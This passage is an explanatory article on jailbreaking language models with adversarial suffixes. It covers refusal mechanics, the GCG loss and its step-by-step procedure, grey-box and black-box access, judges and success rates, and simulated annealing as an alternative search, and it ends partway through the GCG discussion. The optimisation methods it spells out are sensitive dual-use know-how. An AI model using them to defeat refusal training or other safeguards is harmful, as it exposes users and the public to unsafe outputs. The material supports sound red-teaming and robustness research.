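# Simulated annealing and black-box search for adversarial prompt suffixes

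## Refusals, suffixes and what an attacker can see

An adversarial suffix is text that someone adds to the end of a request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. Most suffixes look like noise to a human reader, and people rarely write them by hand. Instead, a program makes a small change to a candidate string, measures how the model's likely reply shifts, and decides whether to keep the change. Simulated annealing is one way to make that decision, and it sometimes accepts a change that makes the string worse. Other programs follow gradients, combine candidates as a genetic algorithm does, or keep only the changes that help. Direct evidence on annealing is thin, and the main test of it on suffixes also uses gradients, so most of what researchers know about this kind of search comes from studies of the other methods.

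### What a refusal is made of

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities at each step depend on all the earlier tokens, including any the user has added to the end of the request.

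*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes refusal training as a fine-tuning phase that guides a model towards replies people judge safe and towards declining potentially harmful requests. The training changes the probabilities of the model's replies rather than adding a separate rule that inspects and blocks requests.

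Much of the change from safety training is in the first few tokens of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and it began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When they forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to start with a stock apology, the share of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The share rose from near zero to over 50% when they made a safety-trained model start with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. They think this happens because training contains almost no replies that start to comply and then refuse. People do not naturally write such examples, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

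An attacker who can make a model likely to begin with a compliant opening has therefore overcome much of its safety training, though how much depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method whose effect extends further into the reply. Across three models, it suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, and the models were more resistant to forced openings.

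Gibberish can raise the probability of a compliant opening partly because a string that means nothing to a person is still a sequence of tokens with definite numerical effects on everything the model computes after it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations (the numbers a model computes at each token) of 13 open models on harmful and harmless instructions. In each model, the difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction that controlled refusal. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga after the direction was added.

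Later work complicates that account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) reviews research that distinguishes a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal persists.

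Suffixes act on this refusal mechanism. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that uses gradients to choose token replacements. For each pairing of request and suffix, they computed a "push", which is how much the suffix reduces the activations' component along the refusal direction. A large push was associated with success on requests the suffix had not been optimised for. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted little.

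Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced where the suffix takes effect. A chat program wraps the user's words in fixed marker tokens, the last of which come between the request and the reply. Blocking the flow of information from the suffix to these last markers consistently made previously successful attacks fail, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all of the information that reached the markers, and the request almost none. Both studies used small open models and suffixes from GCG, so it remains unclear whether suffixes found without gradients work in the same way.

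### The search problem

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave the problem its usual form. Take an invented model that refuses to discuss chess. The request asks for a good first move, and the attacker wants the reply to begin "Sure, here is a good first move". The task is to find the suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible:

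minimise over s in V^L: loss(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where

p(y | x, s) = p(y1 | x, s) × p(y2 | x, s, y1) × … × p(yH | x, s, y1, …, yH−1)

V is the vocabulary, L is the number of tokens in the suffix, and V^L is the set of all strings of that length. The suffix s is one of these strings, x is the request, y is the chosen opening, with tokens y1 to yH, and p is the probability the model assigns. The logarithm turns the product into a sum over tokens, and the minus sign gives a more likely opening a lower loss. Writers on annealing call this loss the energy.

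Suppose the opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.00072, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is about 7.2. If a change to the suffix raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss drops to about 1.0. When the effect of refusal training is concentrated on the start of the reply, raising the first token's probability offers the largest reduction in loss.

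Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting the opening of an answer instead of the whole answer. A request has many acceptable answers, and a loss built on one fixed text would leave out the rest, including some that the model is more likely to produce. A fixed answer also ties the suffix to one request, whereas an affirmative opening can work for many. Targeting only the first token would be too loose, because a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Zou and colleagues therefore used an opening that restates the request.

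Searching for a suffix is hard because the possible strings are numerous and discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the 20 positions that Zou and colleagues used, there are 32,000^20 strings, or about 10^90, which is too many to list. A program also cannot move gradually from one string to a better one, since nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The smallest change it can make is to replace one token, and every string has 20 × 31,999 neighbours at that distance, about 640,000. Scoring all of them would take more than twice as many evaluations as a full GCG run in the 2023 experiments, which tried 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. In practice every method samples a small part of the neighbourhood and needs a rule for choosing the sample. It also needs a rule for what to do when nothing in the sample improves on the current string, because a search that accepts only improvements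 can stall at a poor string that has no better neighbour.

### What one query returns

How well a program can choose its next jump depends on what it learns from each call to the model.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights. A forward pass computes the loss of the current string, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which estimates how the loss would change for each possible token replacement at each position. For the 20-token suffix, this gives about 640,000 estimates. They are linear approximations and often wrong, so GCG uses them only to shortlist replacements, then computes the true loss for a sample of the shortlist.

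Grey-box access gives an attacker a model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) defines it as the ability to query a model and observe its logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities. Each query gives the loss for one string but no information about similar strings. Access may also be partial, and if an interface lists only the few most likely tokens, a query gives no usable number when the target token is not among them.

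A black-box attacker sees only the text of the reply. Almost every random string will get a refusal, so nearly all candidates score the same, and the search has no basis for choosing between them unless it can extract a finer score from the wording. The attacker can instead optimise a suffix on an open model and send the finished string to the closed one in the hope that it transfers.

Papers use these terms loosely, and many call both of the lower levels of access "black-box". Andriushchenko and colleagues, for instance, describe random search on predicted probabilities as a method "for black-box models", although a model that reveals its probabilities is grey-box in the stricter usage. Their summary of results separates the levels more clearly, listing the Llama and Gemma models as giving full access, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as giving log-probabilities, and the Claude models as giving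 tokens only. Those labels describe the interfaces of 2024, which providers can change. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that OpenAI altered how one setting affected the reported log-probabilities, which disabled two published attacks. A search may also use less access than is available, as theirs did when it used log-probabilities on models whose weights were public.

### From a low loss to a harmful answer

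The loss measures the probability that a reply opens with the target words, but the attack's success depends on the rest of the reply. Nurlanov and colleagues call this mismatch the objective gap. A model may produce the target words and then refuse in the next sentence, which is common enough that Ben-Tov and colleagues made it a separate category of failed attack. It may also continue with nonsense or answer a different question. The loss can also stay high when an attack succeeds, because a reply can comply fully but start with different words.

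Lowering the loss does not reliably make a suffix work better on other models. In one long run, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models and periodically tested it on models not used in the optimisation. Success on those models rose during the first half of the run, as the loss fell steeply. In the second half the loss flattened out and success declined, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the source models. A method that reaches a lower loss is therefore a better optimiser, but its value as an attack needs to be tested separately.

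### Success rates and judges

That test is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains a reply that counts as harmful. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, write it as an average over n pairs of request and suffix:

attack success rate = (1/n) × [J(r1) + J(r2) + … + J(rn)]

Here rj is the model's reply to pair j, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The formula can measure quite different quantities. Ball and colleagues hold one suffix fixed and average over requests, which measures how general that suffix is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count a request as broken if J returns 1 for any of up to K replies.

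The choice of K, the number of attempts per request, can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90, with no improvement in the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a suffix, 100 times each, at a commonly used sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of replies and is unrelated to the temperature in annealing). A model judge counted half of the requests as successfully jailbroken, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. Any search that sends many queries to its target has to beat that baseline.

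Two kinds of judge are common. The one that takes less compute checks a reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts it as a success if there are none. Arditi and colleagues, who use such a list, note that this method detects memorised refusals well but does not measure whether the reply is coherent or harmful. Gibberish or a polite change of subject can therefore count as a success.

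The other kind of judge is a language model that reads the reply and grades it. In StrongREJECT, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the model decides whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply scores (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8, which ranges from 0 to 1, and they count anything above 0.5 as a success. A reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and passes. Model judges also make mistakes, and a good study checks them against people, as Ball and colleagues did when they found 98.65% agreement. Every false positive raises the measured success rate, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tracks false positives separately. On one attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, phrase matching and a model judge gave success rates more than 90 percentage points apart.

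*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. Researchers want to draw conclusions about a criterion of harm that they usually cannot apply directly, so they use a judge as a proxy. Precise measurement is not enough, because one could define bad behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning whether the replies are harmful.

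### Who runs these searches

Academic researchers publish most of the methods, often with code. Developers run such searches on their own models as part of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe suffix attacks as a standard tool for automating red teaming. Attackers can use the same programs. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Arditi and colleagues judged that a successful attack on the chat assistants of 2024 would have modest consequences, but expected the consequences to grow as models gained the ability to act in the world.

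A failed search proves little about a model's robustness. If a program tries 250,000 strings and the model refuses every time, the model may be robust or the program may be poor at searching. Nurlanov and colleagues argue that safety evaluations often overestimate robustness for this reason. A lenient judge has the opposite effect, because it counts empty responses as successful attacks. To test a new defence, a developer therefore needs a search at least as good as an attacker's and a judge strict enough to reject those responses.

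## Simulated annealing from 1953 to its first uses on text

Engineers laying out computer circuits faced stalled searches long before anyone looked for adversarial suffixes. One remedy was to let the search accept some changes that made the layout worse, using a rule that physicists had devised for simulating fluids.

### A rule for simulating fluids

In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (1953), Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues wanted to calculate the average properties of a substance made of many interacting particles. At temperature T, such a system follows the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, in which an arrangement of energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. In principle, a computer could place the particles at random many times and average the results, weighting each by exp(−E/kT). In a dense fluid, however,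 almost every random arrangement has some particles too close together, which gives it a high energy and a weight near zero, so nearly all the computing time would go to arrangements that barely affect the average.

They used a random walk that visits each arrangement in proportion to its weight. The computer moves one particle a short random distance and calculates the change in energy. If the energy falls, it keeps the move. If the energy rises by ΔE, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, keeps the move if the number is below exp(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise puts the particle back. After a rejected move, it counts the old arrangement again in the average. This procedure became known as the Metropolis rule, although Marshall Rosenbluth said at a conference in 2003 that he and his wife Arianna had done the work and that Metropolis had only provided computer time.

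The rule produces the right proportions because it balances the moves between each pair of arrangements. Suppose r has higher energy than s, and the walk is as likely to propose s from r as r from s. The walk accepts every proposed move from r to s, but only a fraction exp(−(Er − Es)/kT) of the proposed moves from s to r. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent when the probability of r is that fraction of the probability of s, as it is in the Gibbs distribution. Since the walk can eventually reach any arrangement from any other, it must settle into that distribution. Metropolis and colleagues pointed out that this argument does not establish how long settling takes.

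Their own calculation followed 224 hard discs in a square on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos. Moving every disc once took about three minutes, and each point on the pressure curve took four to five hours. Hard discs have infinite energy if they overlap and zero otherwise, so the computer rejected every move that caused an overlap. The rule's first published results therefore never used the random draw, which is the part that matters most for annealing.

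They chose a move size at which the computer rejected about half the moves, because it would reject most larger moves, and smaller ones would hardly change the arrangement. A suffix search involves a similar choice, because replacing several tokens at once searches more widely than replacing one but is more likely to ruin a good string.

### From simulation to optimisation

Thirty years later, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi used the rule to design computers in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1983). They compared improvement-only search to quenching, in which a hot material cools so fast that its atoms freeze into a disordered state. Growing a good crystal requires annealing, in which the material is melted and then cooled slowly, with a long time spent near the freezing point. They replaced the physical energy with the quantity they wanted to minimise, and kT with a control parameter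 in the same units. Lowering this parameter during the run turned a sampling method into an optimisation method. The physicist Vladimír Černý independently developed a similar approach, and they acknowledged his manuscript, which reached them after they had submitted their own.

One of their test problems was to divide a microprocessor with about 5,000 logic gates between two chips. A signal that crosses from one chip to the other needs a pin on each, so they minimized the number of external connections plus a penalty for an uneven split. With a random split, each chip needed about 3,000 pins. Moving gates one at a time and accepting only improvements reduced this to between 677 and 730 pins per chip over several runs. Annealing produced one chip with 353 pins and one with 321.

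They began that run at a temperature of 10, where the search accepted nearly every move, and multiplied the temperature by 0.9 at each stage. A stage ended after an average of ten accepted moves per gate, or when attempted moves exceeded 100 times the number of gates. If three stages in a row ended without reaching ten accepted moves per gate, they considered the system frozen and stopped.

Simulated annealing settles the large features of a solution at high temperatures and works out the details at lower ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this was more important than its ability to escape poor solutions by accepting some changes for the worse. They illustrated the progression from large features to details with the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Their 400 cities lay in nine clusters separated by gaps. At a temperature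 of 1.2, the route within each cluster was still disordered, but jumps across more than one gap had already disappeared. Below 0.4, the links between clusters stopped changing, while the paths within each cluster continued to improve.

It is unclear whether suffixes have large and small features in this sense. Cities in different clusters are far apart, so a jump between clusters adds more to the length of a route than a jump within one. The tokens of a suffix have no comparable layout, and replacing any one of them can change the loss a little or a lot.

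Each trial also takes less computation in circuit placement than in suffix search. Moving a circuit affects only the connections attached to it, so the computer can update the objective quickly, whereas a suffix search needs a new forward pass for every proposal. In a second circuit problem, the placement of 98 chips on a module, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 250,000 exchanges in 12 minutes on an IBM mainframe, close to the 256,000 candidate strings in a full GCG run of 2023.

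### The algorithm step by step

Kirkpatrick and colleagues list four ingredients: a description of a configuration, a random generator of moves, a cost to minimise and a schedule for the temperature. For a suffix, the configuration is a string of L tokens, a simple move replaces one token at random, and the cost is the loss −log p(y | x, s), where y is the target opening. The search then runs as follows:

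1. Start from some string s, compute its loss and set the annealing temperature T to a high value.
2. Propose a neighbouring string s′ by making a random move.
3. Compute the difference D = loss(s′) − loss(s).
4. If D is zero or negative, replace s with s′. If D is positive, replace s with s′ with probability exp(−D/T), and otherwise keep s.
5. If the current string has the lowest loss so far, save a copy.
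6. Lower T according to the cooling schedule, and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out or the search has stopped moving.

Some versions hold the temperature T constant for many proposals before lowering it, as the circuit experiments did. The search saves a copy of its best string because it may leave that string and never return to it.

With this particular loss, the Metropolis rule has a simple reading. Since D is the logarithm of the old probability of the target opening minus the logarithm of the new one, the chance of accepting a worse string is

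exp(−D/T) = (new probability / old probability)^(1/T)

If a change halves the probability of the opening, the search accepts it half the time at T = 1, a quarter of the time at T = 0.5, and once in 1,024 times at T = 0.1. At T = 0 it never accepts a change that lowers the probability, so it is the same as plain random search except in how it handles ties.

A temperature is meaningful only relative to the loss it is used with. If one program sums the loss over a ten-token opening and another averages it, every difference D is ten times larger in the first program, which needs a temperature ten times higher to behave the same way.

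### An example with three states

A simple example has three strings, A, B and C, in a row, with losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.2. The search can move only between neighbours, so it has to pass through B to get from A to C. At each step it proposes a move left or right with equal probability, and it stays put if the move would take it off the end of the row.

A greedy search that starts at A never moves, since its only neighbour is worse. Annealing can leave A by crossing the barrier of D = 0.5. It accepts a proposed move to B with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37, at T = 0.5, and with probability exp(−5), or about 0.007, at T = 0.1. Both of B's neighbours are better, so from B the search moves to C or back to A with equal probability. Reaching C from A takes about 13 steps on average at T = 0.5 and about 596 at T = 0.1.

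The higher temperature also makes it easier to leave C. Climbing from C to B raises the loss by 1.3, which the search accepts with probability 0.07 at T = 0.5 and about two in a million at T = 0.1. If the temperature stays fixed for long enough, the share of time spent in each state approaches the Gibbs distribution:

| Annealing temperature | A (loss 1.0) | B (loss 1.5) | C (loss 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
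| 2 | 31% | 24% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.0002% | 99.97% |

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) explain in *Simulated Annealing* that sampling at a very low temperature would yield an optimal solution with high probability, but the time needed to reach equilibrium can be excessive. A search at a high temperature reaches an optimal solution sooner but does not stay there. Cooling is meant to combine the speed of the hot search early on with the selectivity of the cold one at the end.

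### The convergence theorem

Under some cooling schedules, annealing is certain to find the lowest loss in the limit of infinite time. Hajek established the exact condition in 1988 in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, and it depends on the height of the barriers. Each starting state has a route to a global minimum whose highest point is as low as possible, and the climb from that state is the loss at that point minus the starting loss. The largest such climb over all starting states is d*. In the three-state example, d* is 0.5, the climb from A to B.

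As Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis present the theorem, the probability that the search is at a global minimum approaches 1 if and only if the temperature T(t) at step t falls to zero and

exp(−d*/T(1)) + exp(−d*/T(2)) + exp(−d*/T(3)) + … = ∞

Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the deepest trap in one attempt. If the sum is infinite, the search will keep escaping however long it runs, but if the sum is finite, the search may enter a trap and never leave.

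If the schedule is T(t) = c/log(1 + t), each term becomes (1 + t)^(−d*/c), and the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d*. In the example, c = 0.5 gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. Halving c to 0.25 gives 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 0.65, so a search that starts at A may stay there forever.

Logarithmic cooling is extremely slow. With T = 2/log(1 + k), the temperature takes about 485 million steps to reach 0.1, which is about 1,900 times as many evaluations as a full GCG run. The constant 2 covers barriers of up to 2 in the loss. To cross a barrier of 2, the search has to pass through a string that makes the opening about 7.4 times less likely. For barriers of up to 4, the constant would have to double, and the number of steps would rise to about 2 × 10^17. Nobody knows the highest barrier for a given model and request, so an attacker could not choose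 the constant with confidence.

Practitioners usually cool geometrically instead. Lowering the temperature by 1% a step takes it from 2 to 0.1 in about 300 steps. This schedule isn't guaranteed to converge to a global minimum, because the terms in Hajek's sum shrink so quickly that the total is finite whenever there is a barrier to cross.

Even with a schedule that satisfies the theorem, the guarantee is weak. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis compare bounds on the probability that a search has not visited a global minimum after a given number of steps. The bound falls as a power of the number of steps for logarithmic cooling, but exponentially for a search at any fixed temperature, including a random walk that doesn't use the loss. Over very long runs, the random walk therefore has the better guarantee. They conclude that such results are "largely irrelevant" in practice, because the constants in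 the bounds are often larger than the number of possible solutions. These bounds therefore can't be used to show that annealing is better than checking every solution.

They also found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than keeping it constant. An experiment that aims to show that cooling helps suffix search should therefore include a run at a well-chosen constant temperature, as well as one that accepts only improvements.

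The theorem also concerns finding the best possible solution, which is more than an attacker needs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that large problems with conflicting constraints tend to have many solutions of nearly equal quality, so the absolute best is hardly worth looking for. An attacker has even less reason to look for it when the search minimises a proxy for a harmful answer, such as the loss on the reply's opening.

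### Results on standard problems

The stronger evidence for annealing is experimental, and it is mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarise a large study by David Johnson and colleagues, who tested annealing with geometric cooling on several standard problems. In graph partitioning, a simplified form of the two-chip problem, annealing's solutions were at best about 5% better than those the leading traditional methods found in the same computing time. A traditional method still did better on some graphs with a regular structure. In graph colouring, annealing matched a specialised method but took considerably longer.

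The travelling salesman results are the most relevant to suffix search. Annealing consistently beat repeated searches that accepted only improvements and rearranged two or three links of the route at a time, but lost to the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, which decides at each step how many links to change. A better way of choosing moves helped more than a better rule for accepting them. Gradients also give a suffix search a better way of choosing moves, so comparing annealing without gradients to a greedy search with them would not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule.

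The cooling schedule also affects the result. In another study that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis cite, solutions to the same graph partitioning problem differed in quality by as much as 10% depending on the schedule. One way to choose a schedule is to measure how fast the average cost changes with temperature, which corresponds to specific heat in physics. Kirkpatrick and colleagues recommended cooling slowly where this rate is high, because the important rearrangements happen there. Measuring the rate takes extra evaluations, and on a language model each evaluation is a query.

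### Restarts, iterated local search and parallel tempering

Annealing is one of several ways to keep a search from getting stuck. The simplest alternative is to run a greedy search many times from random starting points and keep the best result. This works well when a good share of the starting points lead to good solutions, but poorly when many parts of a solution must be correct at the same time.

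Suppose a string has 20 positions, each an independent copy of the three-state example, and the total loss is the sum over positions. A greedy search that takes the first improvement it finds leaves a given position at C half the time: always if it starts at C, half the time if it starts at B, and never if it starts at A. All 20 positions end at C about once in a million restarts. Annealing can cross the barriers one at a time, raising the loss by 0.5 each time, without giving up the positions already at C. The temperature still has to fall low enough, because in the long run all 20 positions are at C less than 1% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 99% of the time at T = 0.1.

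Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a similar example by Hajek with three states per position. With a suitable temperature, the expected time to reach the best solution grew only polynomially with the number of positions, and annealing outperformed restarts. They hoped the result would extend to problems in which the positions interact weakly, but knew of no proof. The tokens of a suffix may interact strongly, so the example does not establish that annealing outperforms restarts on suffixes.

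Iterated local search keeps more of its progress than restarting does. It runs a greedy search until it stalls, makes a larger random change to the result, and runs the greedy search again from there. It then continues from either the new stalling point or the old one. In the three-state example, a jump of two places takes it straight from A to C. Iterated local search compares only the stalling points, whereas annealing accepts or rejects each small move. Some versions use the Metropolis rule to choose between stalling points, which makes them a hybrid of iterated local search and annealing.

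Parallel tempering runs several copies of the search at once, each at its own fixed temperature. Every so often it proposes that two copies exchange their current strings. For copies i and j, with temperatures Ti and Tj and losses Ei and Ej, it accepts the exchange with probability

min(1, exp[(1/Ti − 1/Tj) × (Ei − Ej)])

Suppose the copy at T = 0.1 is stuck at A while the copy at T = 0.5 has found C. The exponent is (10 − 2) × (1.0 − 0.2) = 6.4, so the exchange always goes ahead, and the cold copy receives the better string without crossing the barrier itself. If their positions were reversed, the exponent would be −6.4 and the exchange would happen about once in 600 proposals. Hot copies can keep exploring throughout the run, whereas an annealing search that cools too early cannot warm up again. The disadvantage is that ten copies sharing a fixed number of queries get a tenth of the proposals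 each.

### Early attacks on text classifiers

Researchers applied the Metropolis rule to adversarial text before chat assistants were the usual target. They attacked classifiers, models that assign a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. They changed a few words so that the classifier gave the wrong label while a human reader would still give the right one.

Changing words raises a complication that moving particles does not. A program that uses a language model to suggest replacements may propose a common word in place of a rare one far more often than the reverse. The traffic argument of 1953 requires equal chances in both directions. Hastings removed this requirement in 1970, a step that Lopes (2026), in *Top 10 most cited MCMC papers, chronologically*, lists among the foundations of the field. The resulting Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts a move from x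 to x′ with probability

min(1, [π(x′) × g(x | x′)] / [π(x) × g(x′ | x)])

Here π is the distribution the walk should sample from, and g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. When proposals are equally likely in both directions, the two g terms cancel and the original rule remains.

*Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) uses this rule in an attack called MHA. The attack has to produce sentences that read fluently and fool the classifier, with as few calls to the classifier as possible. Its black-box version samples from

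π(x) ∝ LM(x) × C(ỹ | x)

where LM(x) is the probability a language model gives to the sentence, and C(ỹ | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label ỹ. Since the formula needs the classifier's probabilities, this version is grey-box in the stricter usage.

For example, suppose an edit makes the sentence half as probable under the language model but raises the classifier's probability for the wrong label from 0.10 to 0.12. If the program is equally likely to propose this edit and its reverse, the acceptance ratio is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the attack accepts the edit 60% of the time. If the program is twice as likely to propose this edit as its reverse, the chance of acceptance drops to 30%.

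The attack is close to simulated annealing. It applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to the loss −log LM(x) − log C(ỹ | x), but keeps the temperature fixed at 1 instead of lowering it. The suffix loss of Zou and colleagues has no counterpart to the first term, only to the second, so it does not favour readable text.

Later attacks used the sampler more as a search tool than as a way to draw exact samples. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) runs a Metropolis–Hastings walk whose proposals come from a random word-editing process. From the adversarial candidates it finds, it keeps the one that changes the classifier's label with the smallest modification. *R&R* (2021), which also relates its search for adversarial sentences to Metropolis–Hastings sampling, reports that leaving out part of the exact calculation biased the search towards higher-scoring sentences and made the attack more effective. This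 bias would distort the averages physicists compute from samples, but it helps an attacker, who needs only one good sentence.

Success rates for attacks on classifiers depend heavily on whether the altered text keeps its meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT, a language model often adapted for classification. Using human ratings of individual substitutions and a probabilistic analysis, they estimated that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. If a substitution turns a positive review into a negative one, the classifier is right to change its label. By adding a post-processing step, they reduced the success rates of the leading attacks to below 5%. They did not measure the Metropolis–Hastings attacks separately,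 but those attacks also edit words and are open to the same objection.

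## Gradient and genetic suffix search in 2023

The word-editing attacks could change only a few words, because the altered text had to keep its meaning. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added new tokens to the text without changing the original words. They wanted the same tokens, which they called universal triggers, to work on any input. In 2023, a method derived from theirs became the best-known search for suffixes against chat assistants.

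### From triggers to prompts

A trigger search starts from filler, such as the word "the" repeated, and replaces tokens to lower the average loss over a batch of inputs. Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. To estimate the effect of replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′, the program computes

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · ∇L

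where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Doing this for the whole vocabulary takes less computation than running the model once. The program keeps a few promising tokens for each position, then works from left to right, computing the true loss of the combinations and carrying the best ones forward.

Wallace and colleagues cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 46% by adding a one-word trigger, to 29.1% with three words, and to 13% with ten. They also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" made one of these models label 99.43% of the pairs that did follow as contradictions. On such pairs, triggers optimised on two models did slightly more damage to a third that was not used in the search. A trigger found on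 a small version of the text generator GPT-2 also made a larger version produce racist text, but GPT-2 had no refusal training for the trigger to overcome.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) adapted the search to test what a model had already learned. They searched for tokens that made the right answer most likely when added to fill-in-the-blank questions. With these tokens and no further training, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they wrote by hand. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and shortlists the k tokens with the best gradient estimates. It then runs the model once for each token and keeps the best.

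Zou and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had reported failing to produce reliable attacks on models with refusal training through automated search. Zou's group suspected that the field's focus on classifiers was partly to blame, since fooling a classifier with an unreadable string proves little.

### One step of GCG

GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, is a small extension of AutoPrompt. It treats each token of the suffix as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The gradient with respect to the entry for token i at position t is

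G(t, i) = g(t) · W(i)

where g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position t, and W(i) is the embedding of token i. Within a position, this ranks tokens exactly as the trigger formula does, because the part it leaves out is the same for every candidate. One step then runs as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current string to obtain G for every position and token.
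2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative values.
3. Build a batch of B strings. Each one differs from the current string at one random position, where it has a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Compute the true loss of every string in the batch, and make the string with the lowest loss the new current string.

With the 2023 settings, the shortlists hold 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, or 5,120 possible replacements, and the program tests at most 512 of them. GCG spreads these tests over the whole suffix, whereas AutoPrompt would use all 512 on one position.

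The fourth instruction moves the search to the best string in the batch without comparing it with the current one, so a step can raise the loss if every string in the batch is worse. The published algorithm has no acceptance test and no temperature.

In the three-state example, suppose the batch always contains every neighbour of the current string. A search that accepts only improvements would stall at A, but GCG's rule moves to B, the only candidate, and then to C. It cannot stay at C, so it keeps alternating between B and C. GCG therefore needs a saved copy of the best string, as annealing does.

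The rule fails when the barrier is wider. If a fourth string with a loss of 1.6 lay between B and C, the best neighbour of B would be A, and the search would alternate between A and B forever. Annealing could still cross the barrier by accepting two worse strings in a row. GCG is less likely to loop this way in practice because it samples its candidates. Undoing the last step requires one particular replacement out of 5,120, and a batch of 512 contains it less than 10% of the time.

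Adding the Metropolis rule to the fourth instruction would therefore make GCG reject some worse strings that it now always accepts. A test of annealing on top of GCG compares two ways of accepting worse strings. It does not measure the effect of allowing them in a search that otherwise never accepts them.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in an embedding, but replacing a token can change the embedding by a large amount. For example, suppose each embedding is a single number v and the loss is (v − 1)². The current token has v = 0, so its loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. For a token at v = 1, the estimated change in loss is −2 and the true change is −1, so the estimate is too large but has the right sign. For a token at v = 3, the estimated change is −6, but the loss rises by 3. Ranking tokens by the gradient estimate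 puts the one that raises the loss first because it is farther from the current token.

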